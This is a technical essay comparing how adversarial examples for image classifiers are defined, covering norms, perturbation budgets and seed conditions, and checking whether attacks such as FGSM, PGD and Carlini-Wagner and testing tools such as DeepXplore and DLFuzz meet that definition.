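# Comparing the adversarial examples found by neural network testing methods

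## What counts as an adversarial example under the standard definition?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine learning model, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong but people would still get it right. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made hard-to-see changes to the pixel values of photographs that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, had classified correctly. AlexNet then classified every altered picture in their illustration as an ostrich.

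Researchers in computer security, software testing and formal verification have since written many programs that look for such inputs, but they do not all count the same event as a success. A comparison therefore needs one definition, with conditions that anyone can check on a given input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes that the literature has no consistent definition and adopts a very broad one, any input that an attacker designed to make a model err. But its survey of work on defences found much the same rules in well over fifty papers, and these rules are the core of the standard definition. The attacker receives an example from the data, may change it by no more than a fixed amount, and wins if the model then errs.

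### Classifiers, seeds, labels and oracles

A deep neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. A classifier network is a function from an input to a list of class scores. Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique*, write it as f: ℝᵈ → [0,1]ᵏ, where d is the number of input values and k the number of classes. For MNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits, d is 784 (28 × 28 pixels) and k is 10. The scores sum to 1, and the predicted class, h(x) below, is the one with the largest score.

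Scores of 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25 put an input in class 2, the class with the highest score. If a change to the input lowers the 0.70 to 0.51, the network is less confident but the class stays the same. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) lists such a loss of confidence as a possible goal for an attacker in its own right. Under the standard definition, however, the changed input is not an adversarial example, because its class has not changed.

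The seed is the original input from which a tool starts, usually an image from a test set, and its label is the class that people have given it. An oracle is the rule by which a tool decides that an output is wrong. In ordinary software testing a specification can fill this role. No specification gives the right class of an image that nobody has seen before, so developers fall back on a substitute: the seed's label, the network's own answer on the seed, or the answer of another network. The last of these finds difference-inducing inputs, on which two networks trained for the same task disagree, and such a disagreement is not yet an adversarial example. (Papernot and colleagues use the word "oracle" in another sense, for an attacker's ability to submit inputs and read the outputs.)

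Tools also differ in the access they require to the network. White-box access includes the network's structure and weights, which lets a tool compute gradients (how fast an output changes as each pixel changes). With black-box access, a tool can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be the scores for all classes, the top class and its score, or the top class alone. Either kind of tool may run a targeted search, which looks for an input that the network assigns to one chosen wrong class, or an untargeted search, which accepts any wrong class.

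An attack searches for one changed input, close to its seed, that the network gets wrong. A testing tool, in the software engineering sense, builds a whole set of inputs that exercise the network widely, and someone then checks the set for errors. Many testing tools are fuzzers, which repeatedly mutate inputs at random and often keep the mutants that produce new behaviour inside the network. *FuzzInsight* (2026), an empirical study of how to configure fuzzers, reports that most existing ones still rely mainly on structural coverage, a family of measures of how much of the network the tests have reached. The best known of these is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. Other testing tools count failures directly. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) evaluates its tool by how many violations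 of given specifications it finds in a fixed time, and reports around four times as many as the baseline.

A verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every input in some region. The most important property here is local robustness, which means that the network assigns the same class to every input within a given distance of a seed. A falsifier looks for a violation of a property but can never prove that none exists. An attack is a falsifier for local robustness. If an attack finds no violation, local robustness may hold, or the search may have missed a counterexample.

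### The smallest change, or any change within a budget

Szegedy and colleagues posed the search as a minimisation. For an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a chosen wrong class l, find the change r that

- minimises ‖r‖₂, the Euclidean length of the change,
- subject to h(x + r) = l,
- and with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The solution is the image closest to x that the network assigns to l. An untargeted search solves the problem for each wrong class and keeps the shortest r. Exact solutions are hard to compute, so Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for class l, which falls as the score of l rises. They searched over the weight until the network assigned the result to l. This would give the true minimum if the loss were a convex function of the input, but for neural networks it is not convex, so the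 method returns an approximation.

The other usual form fixes the allowed distance in advance. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attach to each data point a set S of allowed perturbations. In their experiments S contains every change that moves no pixel by more than ε, the perturbation budget. An attack is then an attempt to solve

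max L(x + δ, y) over all δ in S,

where L is the loss for the correct label y. Any δ in S that changes the class will do, and a shorter δ earns no extra credit.

The loss in this formula is a proxy for misclassification. With the usual cross-entropy loss, L is −log of the score that the network gives the correct class. If that score is above one half, no other class can score higher, so an error requires a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. With k classes, if the correct class scores below 1/k, some other class must score higher, so a loss above log k guarantees an error. For ten classes, that threshold is log 10, or about 2.30. Between these two thresholds, the loss alone doesn't determine whether the network made an error, so a tool has to check the predicted class before it reports a success.

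If search were perfect, the minimal form would give more information than a fixed-budget search. Suppose the nearest class changes for three seeds lie at distances 0.05, 0.12 and 0.40. One seed then has an adversarial example within a budget of 0.1, two within 0.3 and all three within 0.5. The minimal distances show which seeds have adversarial examples at any budget, whereas a fixed-budget search shows this for only one ε. In practice, search is never perfect, so the distance an attack reports is only an upper bound on the true minimum. Mądry and colleagues note that one can never be certain that a given attack finds the "most adversarial" example.

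### The conditions one by one

Let c(x) be the true class of an input x, meaning the class people would give it on sight. Under the standard definition, a changed input x′ is an adversarial example for the seed x if all of the following hold.

1. The network classifies the seed correctly: h(x) = c(x).
2. The change is within the budget: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, in a stated norm.
3. The changed input is legal: every pixel value lies in the permitted range, here 0 to 1.
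4. The predicted class changes: h(x′) ≠ h(x).
5. The seed's label still applies: c(x′) = c(x).

Given the network, the seed, its label and x′, a few lines of code can check every item on the list except the last. The last item depends on c, which no program computes. Developers almost always infer from the small size of the change that the label still applies, and only some ask people to look at the results.

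Not every definition requires legal pixel values. Szegedy and colleagues include this requirement, while Matos Júnior and colleagues, in their version of the minimal form, let x′ be any point in ℝᵈ. If the changed image must also be saved as an ordinary 8-bit file, each value must be one of 256 levels spaced 1/255 apart. Rounding to those levels removes any change smaller than half a step and can undo a class change that existed only in floating-point arithmetic.

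The definition is still used in nearly this form. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for analysing and repairing networks, starts from an input x that the model classifies correctly and adds a non-random perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ < ε. The attack succeeds if the model assigns x + δ to a different class. (For targeted attacks, the condition is printed as f(x′) = y_true, presumably a slip for the chosen target class.) The definition does not require x + δ to have legal values or the original label to remain correct. The strict inequality is usually harmless, but on 8-bit images, with ε = 1/255 for the largest change to any pixel value, it forbids every change, whereas "≤" permits one step up or down at every pixel.

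### Norms and budgets: a worked example

A norm turns the difference between two inputs into one number. Four are common. L0 counts the pixels that changed. It is not strictly a norm, but researchers treat it as one. L1 adds up the absolute changes. L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest absolute change to any single pixel.

Changing a four-pixel seed image from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.0) to (0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.0) gives differences of 0, +0.1, −0.2 and 0. Two pixels changed, so L0 is 2. L1 is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, L2 is √(0.01 + 0.04) ≈ 0.224, and L-infinity is 0.2. Suppose two other changes to the same seed also alter the predicted class.

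| Changed input | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.0) | 2 | 0.3 | 0.224 | 0.2 |
| B: (0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.0) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C: (0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The smallest change is B in L0 and C in L2 and L-infinity, while A and B tie in L1. Under the fixed-budget form, which candidates count as adversarial examples also depends on the norm and the budget. Only C counts with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, and only B counts with an L0 budget of one pixel. An L2 budget of 0.25 admits A and C, an L1 budget of 0.3 admits A and B, and an L-infinity budget of 0.3 admits all three. The network, the seed and the wrong answers are the same throughout. A fourth candidate, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, −0.1), has an L-infinity distance of 0.1 but is not an adversarial example under any budget, because its last pixel would have to be darker than black.

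The gaps between norms are much wider for real images. On an MNIST image, an L-infinity budget of 0.3 lets all 784 pixels change by up to 0.3 at once, for an L1 distance of up to about 235 and an L2 distance of up to 8.4. An L0 budget of 100 lets only 100 pixels change, but each can change from black to white, for an L2 distance of up to 10, so each budget allows changes that the other forbids.

Papers also measure the size of a perturbation in different units, so two small figures may not be comparable. Szegedy and colleagues reported "distortion", the square root of the mean squared change per pixel, which is the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixels. Their figure of 0.058 for a small MNIST network corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.6. Papernot and colleagues reported the share of input features that their attack altered, on average 4.02 per cent, or about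 32 pixels of an MNIST image. This is an L0 measure, which counts the altered pixels but not how much each one changed.

A large perturbation is also not enough to produce an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues compared their perturbations with random noise on the same small network. Perturbations optimised for that network, with a distortion of 0.058, reduced its accuracy on the images to zero. Random noise with a larger standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5 per cent of the images. Even when noise had made digits hardly readable, networks still classified about half of them correctly. The inputs that the network misclassifies lie close to the seed but are rare among all the inputs at that distance, so tools have to search for them, and the search method matters a great deal.

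### Seeds that were wrong from the start, and changes that alter the truth

Authors often shorten the list of conditions, and usually nothing goes wrong. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, worked out when something does. They sorted the definitions in the literature by what each one compares with the network's answer on the changed input, h(x′):

- with h(x), the network's answer on the seed (the prediction-change definition);
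- with c(x), the seed's true class (the corrupted-instance definition);
- with c(x′), the true class of the changed input (the error-region definition, so called because x′ has to lie in the region where the network is wrong).

The definitions all agree if the network classified the seed correctly and if small changes never alter the true class, an assumption that Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity". They differ if either assumption fails. The cases below use a seed that shows a handwritten 3.

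| Network's answer on the seed | What the changed image shows | Network's answer on it | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Standard definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | no | no | yes | no |

Requiring a correctly classified seed excludes the second and third rows. In the second row, the network misclassifies the seed and the change corrects the error, but a tool that checks only whether the prediction changed records a success. In the third row, the network makes the same mistake before and after the change. Under the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions, that seed would already count as adversarial, at distance zero. Misclassified seeds occur in practice. One of the linear classifiers that Szegedy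 and colleagues tested got 21.2 per cent of its training images wrong before they were perturbed, so its 0 per cent accuracy on the perturbed set is partly due to errors that the perturbations did not cause.

In the fourth row, the change has turned the 3 into an 8, and the network correctly answers 8. Only the error-region definition and the requirement that the label still applies exclude this case from the failures. In the last row, the digit has also become an 8, but the network still answers 3. This is a real error that the standard definition leaves out, and an attack that looks for a change of class will never report it.

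The prediction-change and error-region definitions can give different distances to the nearest adversarial example, and the difference is clearest when the true rule is a formula. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output 1 exactly when every bit in a chosen set is 1. The true rule c uses a set of |c| bits, and the learned rule h uses a set of |h| bits. Inputs are random bit strings, and distance is the number of bits flipped. They proved that the average distance is |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|) under the prediction-change definition and at most 1 + min(|h|, |c|) under the error-region definition, provided that the two rules differ.

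Suppose the learned rule outputs 1 only when 20 particular bits are all 1, and the true rule requires only 4 of those bits to be 1. In a random string, about ten of the 20 bits are 0, and all of them have to flip before the learned rule changes its output, so the rule looks robust by the prediction-change measure, at about ten flips. But about two flips are usually enough to set all four bits of the true rule to 1, which makes the true answer 1 while the learned rule still outputs 0. The average error-region distance is at most five. If the learned rule is exactly right, there are no errors to reach, so the error-region distance is infinite, but the prediction-change distance is still about ten.

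Diochnos and colleagues conclude that the error-region definition should be the default, but it is hard to apply to image classifiers because it requires the true class of every changed input. They accept that the prediction-change and error-region definitions coincide when the original and changed images look alike to people and the network classifies the original correctly. The standard definition in effect requires both conditions, so it excludes any input on which the two definitions would disagree. A stricter variant, which Diochnos and colleagues attribute to Suggala and co-workers, requires the network's answer to differ from both c(x) and c(x′).

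### How one testing tool encodes the definition

*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepConcolic, a tool that alternates between running the network on a concrete input and solving constraints to obtain the next input. DeepConcolic generates tests for coverage, then uses two definitions in a separate step to check the finished set for adversarial examples.

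Under their Definition 11, a test input t′ is valid if some input t in a reference set O lies within distance b of it (‖t − t′‖ ≤ b). O contains inputs "for which we assume to have a correct classification", such as the training data. The robustness oracle (Definition 12) compares the class that the network assigns to a valid t′ with the class it assigns to O(t′), the nearest input in O. The test passes if the classes match; otherwise, t′ is evidence that the network lacks robustness.

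In the conditions above, b corresponds to the budget ε, and the oracle corresponds to the requirement that the predicted class changes. The label condition is inferred, since a test so close to a known image should belong to the same class. The distance is measured to the nearest reference input, which need not be the input from which the tool derived t′. This suits DeepConcolic because it adds each new test to its collection and may derive the next one from it. Without the validity check, a chain of small steps could end up far from any image with a known class.

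The oracle compares the network's predictions for t′ and O(t′) without consulting a true label, so it detects a change in prediction but doesn't check that the seed was correctly classified. If the network misclassifies O(t′) and classifies t′ correctly, the test fails the oracle and looks like an adversarial example. The assumption about O rules this out only if it means that the network classifies the inputs in O correctly. If it means only that people know their labels, as the example of a training set suggests, testers have to filter out misclassified seeds separately.

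Sun and colleagues set b to 0.3 in L-infinity and to 100 pixels in L0. The closest adversarial examples they found were at the smallest distances possible for 8-bit images, 1/255 and one pixel. The percentage of adversarial examples varied widely between the norms. With neuron coverage as the guide, it was 13.93 per cent under L-infinity and 0.53 per cent under L0 on MNIST, and 0.79 per cent under L-infinity and 5.59 per cent under L0 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. (These are presumably shares of the generated tests, since each of these runs began with a single seed.) Part of the difference may come from the search, because the tool used different solvers for the two norms. By these figures, the MNIST network looks more fragile under L-infinity and the CIFAR-10 network looks more fragile under L0.

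### Is a small norm the right thing to measure?

Gilmer and colleagues think the standard definition is mostly unsuitable for security. They argue that norms are a poor proxy for how similar two images look to people. Images at the same L2 distance from an original can look almost identical to it or badly damaged. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a large change in any of these norms, though a viewer would see only a subtle difference. For example, moving a strip of pixels (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) one place to the right gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0), which is at L-infinity distance 1, the largest possible. Mądry and colleagues concede part of this, calling more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for future research.

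Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that real attackers would keep to such a rule. They looked for a product or system in which an attacker would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Spammers write their messages from scratch and have no seed to stay close to. If a network misclassifies some ordinary test images, an attacker can submit ordinary images unchanged until it gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and the standard definition excludes it by requiring a correctly classified seed.

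Their strongest evidence is an experiment on the MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues, whose best network kept an accuracy above 89 per cent against the strongest attacks in the defence's original tests. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the norm and altered only background pixels, which left the digit readable but reduced the network's accuracy to zero. When they drew a line across the image at a random angle, without knowing the network's weights, the median number of tries before an error was six. In each case the network's prediction changed although the original label still applied. The background changes were very large in every norm, so the standard definition does not count them under the usual budgets. This is a serious omission for anyone who tests a network to find real faults, and it is one reason why some tools check properties other than robustness to small changes.

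The reply appears in the same paper, which Ian Goodfellow co-wrote after helping to introduce the norm-based measure in earlier work. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within ε of a seed, and each of these inputs is given the seed's label even if no person has examined it. Without some rule like this, an automatic evaluation has no correct labels to compare with outside the test set. Goodfellow and his earlier co-authors intended the set-up as a toy problem in which evaluation would be easy, and they hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues report that the solutions do not seem to have carried over so far.

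The standard definition has only partly delivered the easy evaluation of defences it promised. Proving that a network is robust requires solving the maximisation over the whole ball, which is NP-hard in general (no known method solves it efficiently in every case). Weak attacks therefore make a defence look more robust than it is, and Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later turned out to be less robust than reported. Search tools are easier to compare. When a tool reports an adversarial example, it outputs x and x′, and anyone with the network can recompute the distance and both predicted classes, however the tool found the input. A tool's failure to find an adversarial example is still inconclusive. The fixed budget seems to me too narrow a measure of safety, but it is adequate for comparing tools.

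The standard definition works only while ε is small enough for the seed's label to still apply to the changed image. Gilmer and colleagues note that a ball large enough to contain their background changes would also contain images of other digits. In L-infinity, the upper limit is ε = 0.5, where every image can turn into the same uniform grey because no pixel value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 from the middle. The network has to put that grey image in some class, so every correctly classified seed from any other class has a "class change" within ε, although nothing of the original is left to recognise. At 0.3, a common choice for MNIST, black strokes can lighten only to 0.3 and white paper can darken only to 0.7.

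## How do gradient-guided tools search, and do their results meet the definition?

The seed, the norm and the budget determine where an adversarial example may lie, but a tool still has to find one. Gradient-guided tools compute the gradient of some quantity, such as the loss, and move the whole image in the direction that increases it. Attacks and some testing tools both do this, but they increase different quantities and count different outcomes as success.

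### FGSM and PGD

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

L is again the loss for the correct label y, and ∇ₓL is its gradient, with one number for each pixel. A pixel's value increases by ε if its gradient is positive and decreases by ε if its gradient is negative.

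Close to x, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each pixel's gradient times its change. If no pixel may change by more than ε, this sum is largest when every pixel changes by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. For example, with gradients of 3, −0.5 and 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the best changes are +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, which raise the loss by an estimated 0.36. The size of a pixel's gradient doesn't affect how far the pixel should move, because each pixel has its own limit.

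Goodfellow and colleagues show that small changes to many inputs can add up: changing each of n inputs by ε can shift a linear score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. With 784 pixels, weights all of size 0.1, and ε = 0.25, the score shifts by 19.6 if each change has the same sign as its weight. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.7, which helps explain why random noise did so little damage in the experiment of Szegedy and colleagues. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging change in the L-infinity ball. For a deep network, it only approximates that change, because the gradient varies as the input changes.

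The formula can push a pixel below 0 or above 1. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, notes that implementations clip such values back to the legal range. Clipping can't make the change exceed the budget, because the seed's pixel is already in the legal range and clipping only moves the changed pixel closer to it.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each new point. In the notation above, the update that Mądry and colleagues use is

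xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where Π is the projection, which replaces any point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its value in the seed. For an L2 budget, it shrinks the total change to length ε whenever the change is longer than that. Implementations also have to keep the pixels legal, as with FGSM.

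Suppose two pixels of the seed are 0.20 and 0.05, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, and the gradient stays positive for the first and negative for the second. The first pixel moves to 0.24, then 0.28, then 0.32, which the projection cuts to 0.30. The second moves to 0.01 and then to −0.03, which clipping raises to 0, although the budget alone allows values down to −0.05.

Every PGD step ends with a projection, so the result satisfies the distance condition whether or not the attack succeeds. Saving the image as an 8-bit file can still break the condition slightly, because pixel values are rounded. With ε = 0.3, a black pixel may rise to 0.3, which is 76.5 on the file's 0 to 255 scale, and rounding up to 77 gives about 0.302. This doesn't happen if the seed is an 8-bit image and ε is a whole number of 255ths. The projection doesn't guarantee the other conditions, so the tester still has to check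 them.

PGD can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The maxima it found lay far apart, but their loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjecture that no other method that uses only gradients will find much higher maxima, though they accept that isolated ones may exist. This is decent support for using PGD as a benchmark for other gradient-guided tools, but it is not a proof and comes from a small number of networks.

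### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD may use the whole budget. The attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced instead looks for the shortest change that reaches a chosen wrong class t. In its L2 version, it solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ), with x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

Z(x′) is the list of logits, the raw class scores before the network rescales them to sum to 1. The search varies w, which can take any value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel of x′ lies between 0 and 1, so the image is valid without clipping.

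The second term measures how far the logit of class t is below that of the leading class. If the leading class has a logit of 9 and t has 4, the gap is 5, and reducing it can be worthwhile even if the image moves further from the seed. Carlini and Wagner set κ, the margin by which t must lead, to 0. Once t has caught up, the second term is constant and only the distance matters, so the search moves the image back towards the seed until it is close to the boundary between the classes. The image hardly leaves the seed if c is too small, while too large a c makes it cross the boundary quickly with the distance having little effect on the search. Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest c that works.

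This is the minimal form of Szegedy and colleagues with a different second term. Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates for that term, and the results from the best and the worst differed in quality by a factor of about three. The worst was the cross-entropy loss, which earlier work had suggested most often.

The attack makes the distance small but sets no upper limit. Carlini and Wagner counted a success "no matter how much change was required", so calculating a success rate for a fixed ε requires discarding the results beyond ε. The norm has to match as well, so they built separate versions for the other norms. For L0, they run the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least, until the attack fails. For L-infinity, they penalise only changes above a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes are below it.

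They were stricter than most about legal images. They rounded each result to 8-bit values and, if rounding had undone the misclassification, adjusted the image pixel by pixel to restore it before counting it. They were less strict about seeds. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they started from 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they took the first 1,000 test images, even though their CIFAR-10 network was only 80 per cent accurate. They note that an attack that can pick the easiest wrong class needs no change when the seed is already misclassified.

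Versions of the attack also differ between code libraries. *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes one such library, gives an untargeted form in which the second term is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. It also presents c as a setting to choose, rather than a value found by binary search. Results labelled "Carlini-Wagner" may therefore come from rather different searches.

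### DeepXplore: making networks disagree

Software testers have long used differential testing, which means running several programs that do the same job on the same input and looking for different outputs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to neural networks. Its tool, also called DeepXplore, takes unlabelled seeds and at least two networks trained for the same task. The experiments used three networks for each dataset.

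1. Take a seed that all the networks put in the same class, c.
2. Pick one network, j, at random. The search will try to push this one away from c.
3. Pick a neuron n that no test has activated so far.
4. Compute the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the joint objective Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x).
5. Alter the gradient so that the next step respects a chosen constraint, such as "change only the lighting", and take the step.
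6. If network j now disagrees with the others, save the image, update the record of covered neurons and go to the next seed. Otherwise return to step 3.

Fₖ(x)[c] is the score that network k gives class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n. The first two parts of the objective reward disagreement and the third rewards neuron coverage, with λ₁ and λ₂ as weights. Suppose three networks score the seed's class at 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99, and DeepXplore picks the third network. With λ₁ = 1 and the coverage term left out, the objective starts at 0.98 + 0.97 − 0.99 = 0.96. If the scores are 0.90, 0.88 and 0.35 some steps later, the objective has risen to 1.43. By then the third network probably predicts another class, which ends the search on this seed.

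DeepXplore keeps changing an image until the networks' outputs differ, and the whole run ends when the tests reach a chosen level of neuron coverage. It never measures how far the image has moved from the seed, whereas PGD projects the image back into a ball around the seed after every step.

The constraints decide what kind of change the image undergoes. Pei and colleagues used three for images:

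- Lighting. Every pixel goes up or down by the same amount, and the sign of the average gradient decides which.
- Occlusion. Only the pixels inside one small rectangle may change, as if something were blocking part of the camera. The rectangle can go anywhere in the image.
- Blackout. Several tiny square patches may get darker but never brighter, like dirt on a lens.

DeepXplore also tests malware detectors, where its changes must keep the program working. For Android apps, it may add entries to the manifest (the file in which an app declares its components and permissions) but may not delete any. For images, it restricts pixel values to whole numbers from 0 to 255, so its outputs are valid 8-bit images.

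A lighting change easily exceeds the usual budgets. If each step brightens a picture by 10 of the 255 grey levels, the L-infinity distance after eight steps is 80/255, or about 0.31, which is above the common MNIST budget of 0.3. The L2 distance on an MNIST image can then reach 8.8. Pei and colleagues report only L1 distances, with averages between 171 and 283 in six MNIST runs, and they don't give the pixel scale. If it runs from 0 to 1, an average L1 distance above 235 implies an average L-infinity distance above 0.3. Two of the three runs that used the coverage term exceeded 235, as did one of the three without it.

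By contrast, an occluding rectangle of 10 × 10 pixels stays within an L0 budget of 100 but can reach the largest possible L-infinity distance.

### What a difference-inducing input shows

Each image DeepXplore saves is a difference-inducing input, meaning that the networks disagree about it, but the disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong. Suppose a tester wants to examine network A and uses network B as the companion. The seed shows a handwritten 3, and both networks classify it as 3. After some steps, A still classifies the image as 3, but B classifies it as 8, so DeepXplore saves it. A person can see that B is wrong and A is right, so the image is not an adversarial example for A. The objective discourages this outcome when DeepXplore picks A as the network to push away from the original label, but doesn't rule it out. In other rounds, DeepXplore picks B.

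Agreement on the seed can also be misleading, because both networks may misclassify it in the same way. If A then classifies the modified image correctly and B does not, DeepXplore still saves the image as a difference.

The difficulty of the search depends as much on the network used for comparison as on the network under test. Pei and colleagues compared a small digit classifier, LeNet-1, with slightly altered copies of itself. When the copy had one fewer or one more filter in each convolutional layer, the search needed about 70 steps on average to find a disagreement. When the training sets differed by 100 of 60,000 images, it needed about 616. When they differed by one image, it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. The network under test and its adversarial examples were the same in every case. A count of difference-inducing inputs therefore describes a group of networks, unlike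 local robustness, which is a property of a single network.

### DLFuzz: one network and its own first answer

Finding a second network for the same task can be a nuisance, and Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, set out to remove the need for one. Their tool compares a network with itself, before and after the change. It takes an unlabelled image x, puts it on a list and works through the list:

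1. Take an image from the list and record the class c that the network predicts for it, along with the k classes that score just below c (four by default).
2. Select m neurons to activate (ten by default).
3. Compute the gradient of the sum of the k rival scores, minus the score of c, plus λ times the summed outputs of the selected neurons.
4. Turn the gradient into a small perturbation and apply it repeatedly, three times by default.
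5. After each application, check the predicted class, the neuron coverage and the L2 distance from x. If coverage has improved enough and the distance is below 0.02, put the new image on the list for further mutation.
6. If the class has changed, save the image as an adversarial input and take the next one from the list.

Guo and colleagues offer four ways to select neurons: choosing those that past tests activated often, those that past tests activated rarely, those with the largest weights, or those whose output is close to the activation threshold. In their published algorithm, DLFuzz computes the gradient once for each image on the list, so every time it applies the gradient, it changes the image in the same direction. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step.

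The limit of 0.02 decides which images stay on the list. It isn't a perturbation budget, because an image whose class has changed goes into the results whether or not it is within the limit. The reported average distances support this, at about 0.27 and 0.28 for the adversarial inputs of two of the MNIST networks. Guo and colleagues print no formula for the distance and refer instead to the computation in DeepFool, an earlier attack, so we can't tell whether 0.02 is an L2 distance without checking the code. The run commands in the *DLFuzz* code repository take the network, the selection strategy, the activation threshold and the numbers of neurons and mutations, but neither a label nor a maximum distance.

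Guo and colleagues write that they compare the mutated image with the original, but their printed algorithm compares it with the image most recently taken from the list, which can lead to a false alarm. Suppose the network classifies the original as 3 and a mutant as 8, and the mutant is close to the original and improves coverage. The algorithm adds the mutant to both the results and the list. When it later takes the mutant from the list, the reference class is 8, so a further mutation that returns the classification to 3 counts as another adversarial input.

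Because the seeds have no labels, DLFuzz also accepts seeds that the network gets wrong. This hardly matters on MNIST, where the networks are about 98 or 99 per cent accurate, but it may matter on ImageNet. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2020) report in *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* that VGG-19, one of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested, is 71.3 per cent accurate. At that rate, 20 randomly chosen photographs would include about six that the network already misclassifies, and DLFuzz would count any change of class on those six as an adversarial example.

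Guo and colleagues checked the labels by looking at all 366 adversarial inputs from their experiments, and found none that had turned into a picture of something else. This is better evidence for this condition than most attack papers offer, though it covers only these results.

### The results against the conditions

| Condition | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepXplore | DLFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
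| Network classifies the seed correctly | Tester has to select such seeds | Tester has to select such seeds | Not checked; the networks only have to agree | Not checked |
| Change is within the budget | Always, by projection | Made small, but with no upper limit | No limit | Limit covers the images kept for mutation, not the results |
| Pixel values are legal | Yes, with clipping | Yes, through tanh | Yes, through the constraints | No clipping step in the published algorithm |
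| Predicted class changes | Tester checks the result | Yes, when the attack succeeds | For at least one network, perhaps not the one of interest | Yes, but the reference may be a mutant |
| Seed's label still applies | Inferred from a small ε | Inferred from a small distance | Assumed from realistic constraints | Inferred; people checked 366 results |

The attacks produce outputs that don't meet the definition only if a tester is careless about seeds or forgets to apply the budget, whereas DeepXplore and DLFuzz can produce such outputs even when they work as designed. Many of the two tools' outputs may still be adversarial examples in the standard sense. A tester who has a label for each seed can find these by running every saved image through the network of interest, computing its distance from the seed, and keeping the images that meet the definition. This filter probably removes few of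 DLFuzz's images on MNIST, because DLFuzz makes small changes. It could remove most of the images DeepXplore produces with the lighting constraint if the budget is an L-infinity one.

Lee and colleagues partly did this in their own comparison. They describe DeepXplore and DLFuzz as versions of one algorithm that differ mainly in which neurons they select, and they ran DeepXplore on a single network with labelled seeds that the network classified correctly. This meets the seed condition and removes the doubt about which network erred. They only partly met the distance condition, because they kept the L2 distance within 0.05 "on average" and individual inputs may lie further away. Using a single network also removes DeepXplore's main idea, the disagreement between networks, so what they measured under that name is only its rule for choosing neurons.

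### Why DeepXplore allows visible changes

Pei and colleagues knew about adversarial examples but chose not to use tiny perturbations. They argue that an attack has to keep its changes invisible because, after a visible change, a person would have to look at the image and decide the right answer. Looking for disagreement between networks removes the need for that person, so a tool can test visible changes that real systems will meet, such as darker pictures, blocked cameras and dirty lenses. In their leading example, a driving network steers left on a photograph of a bend but right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version, an error an engineer would want to know about whatever the L-infinity distance between the two images.

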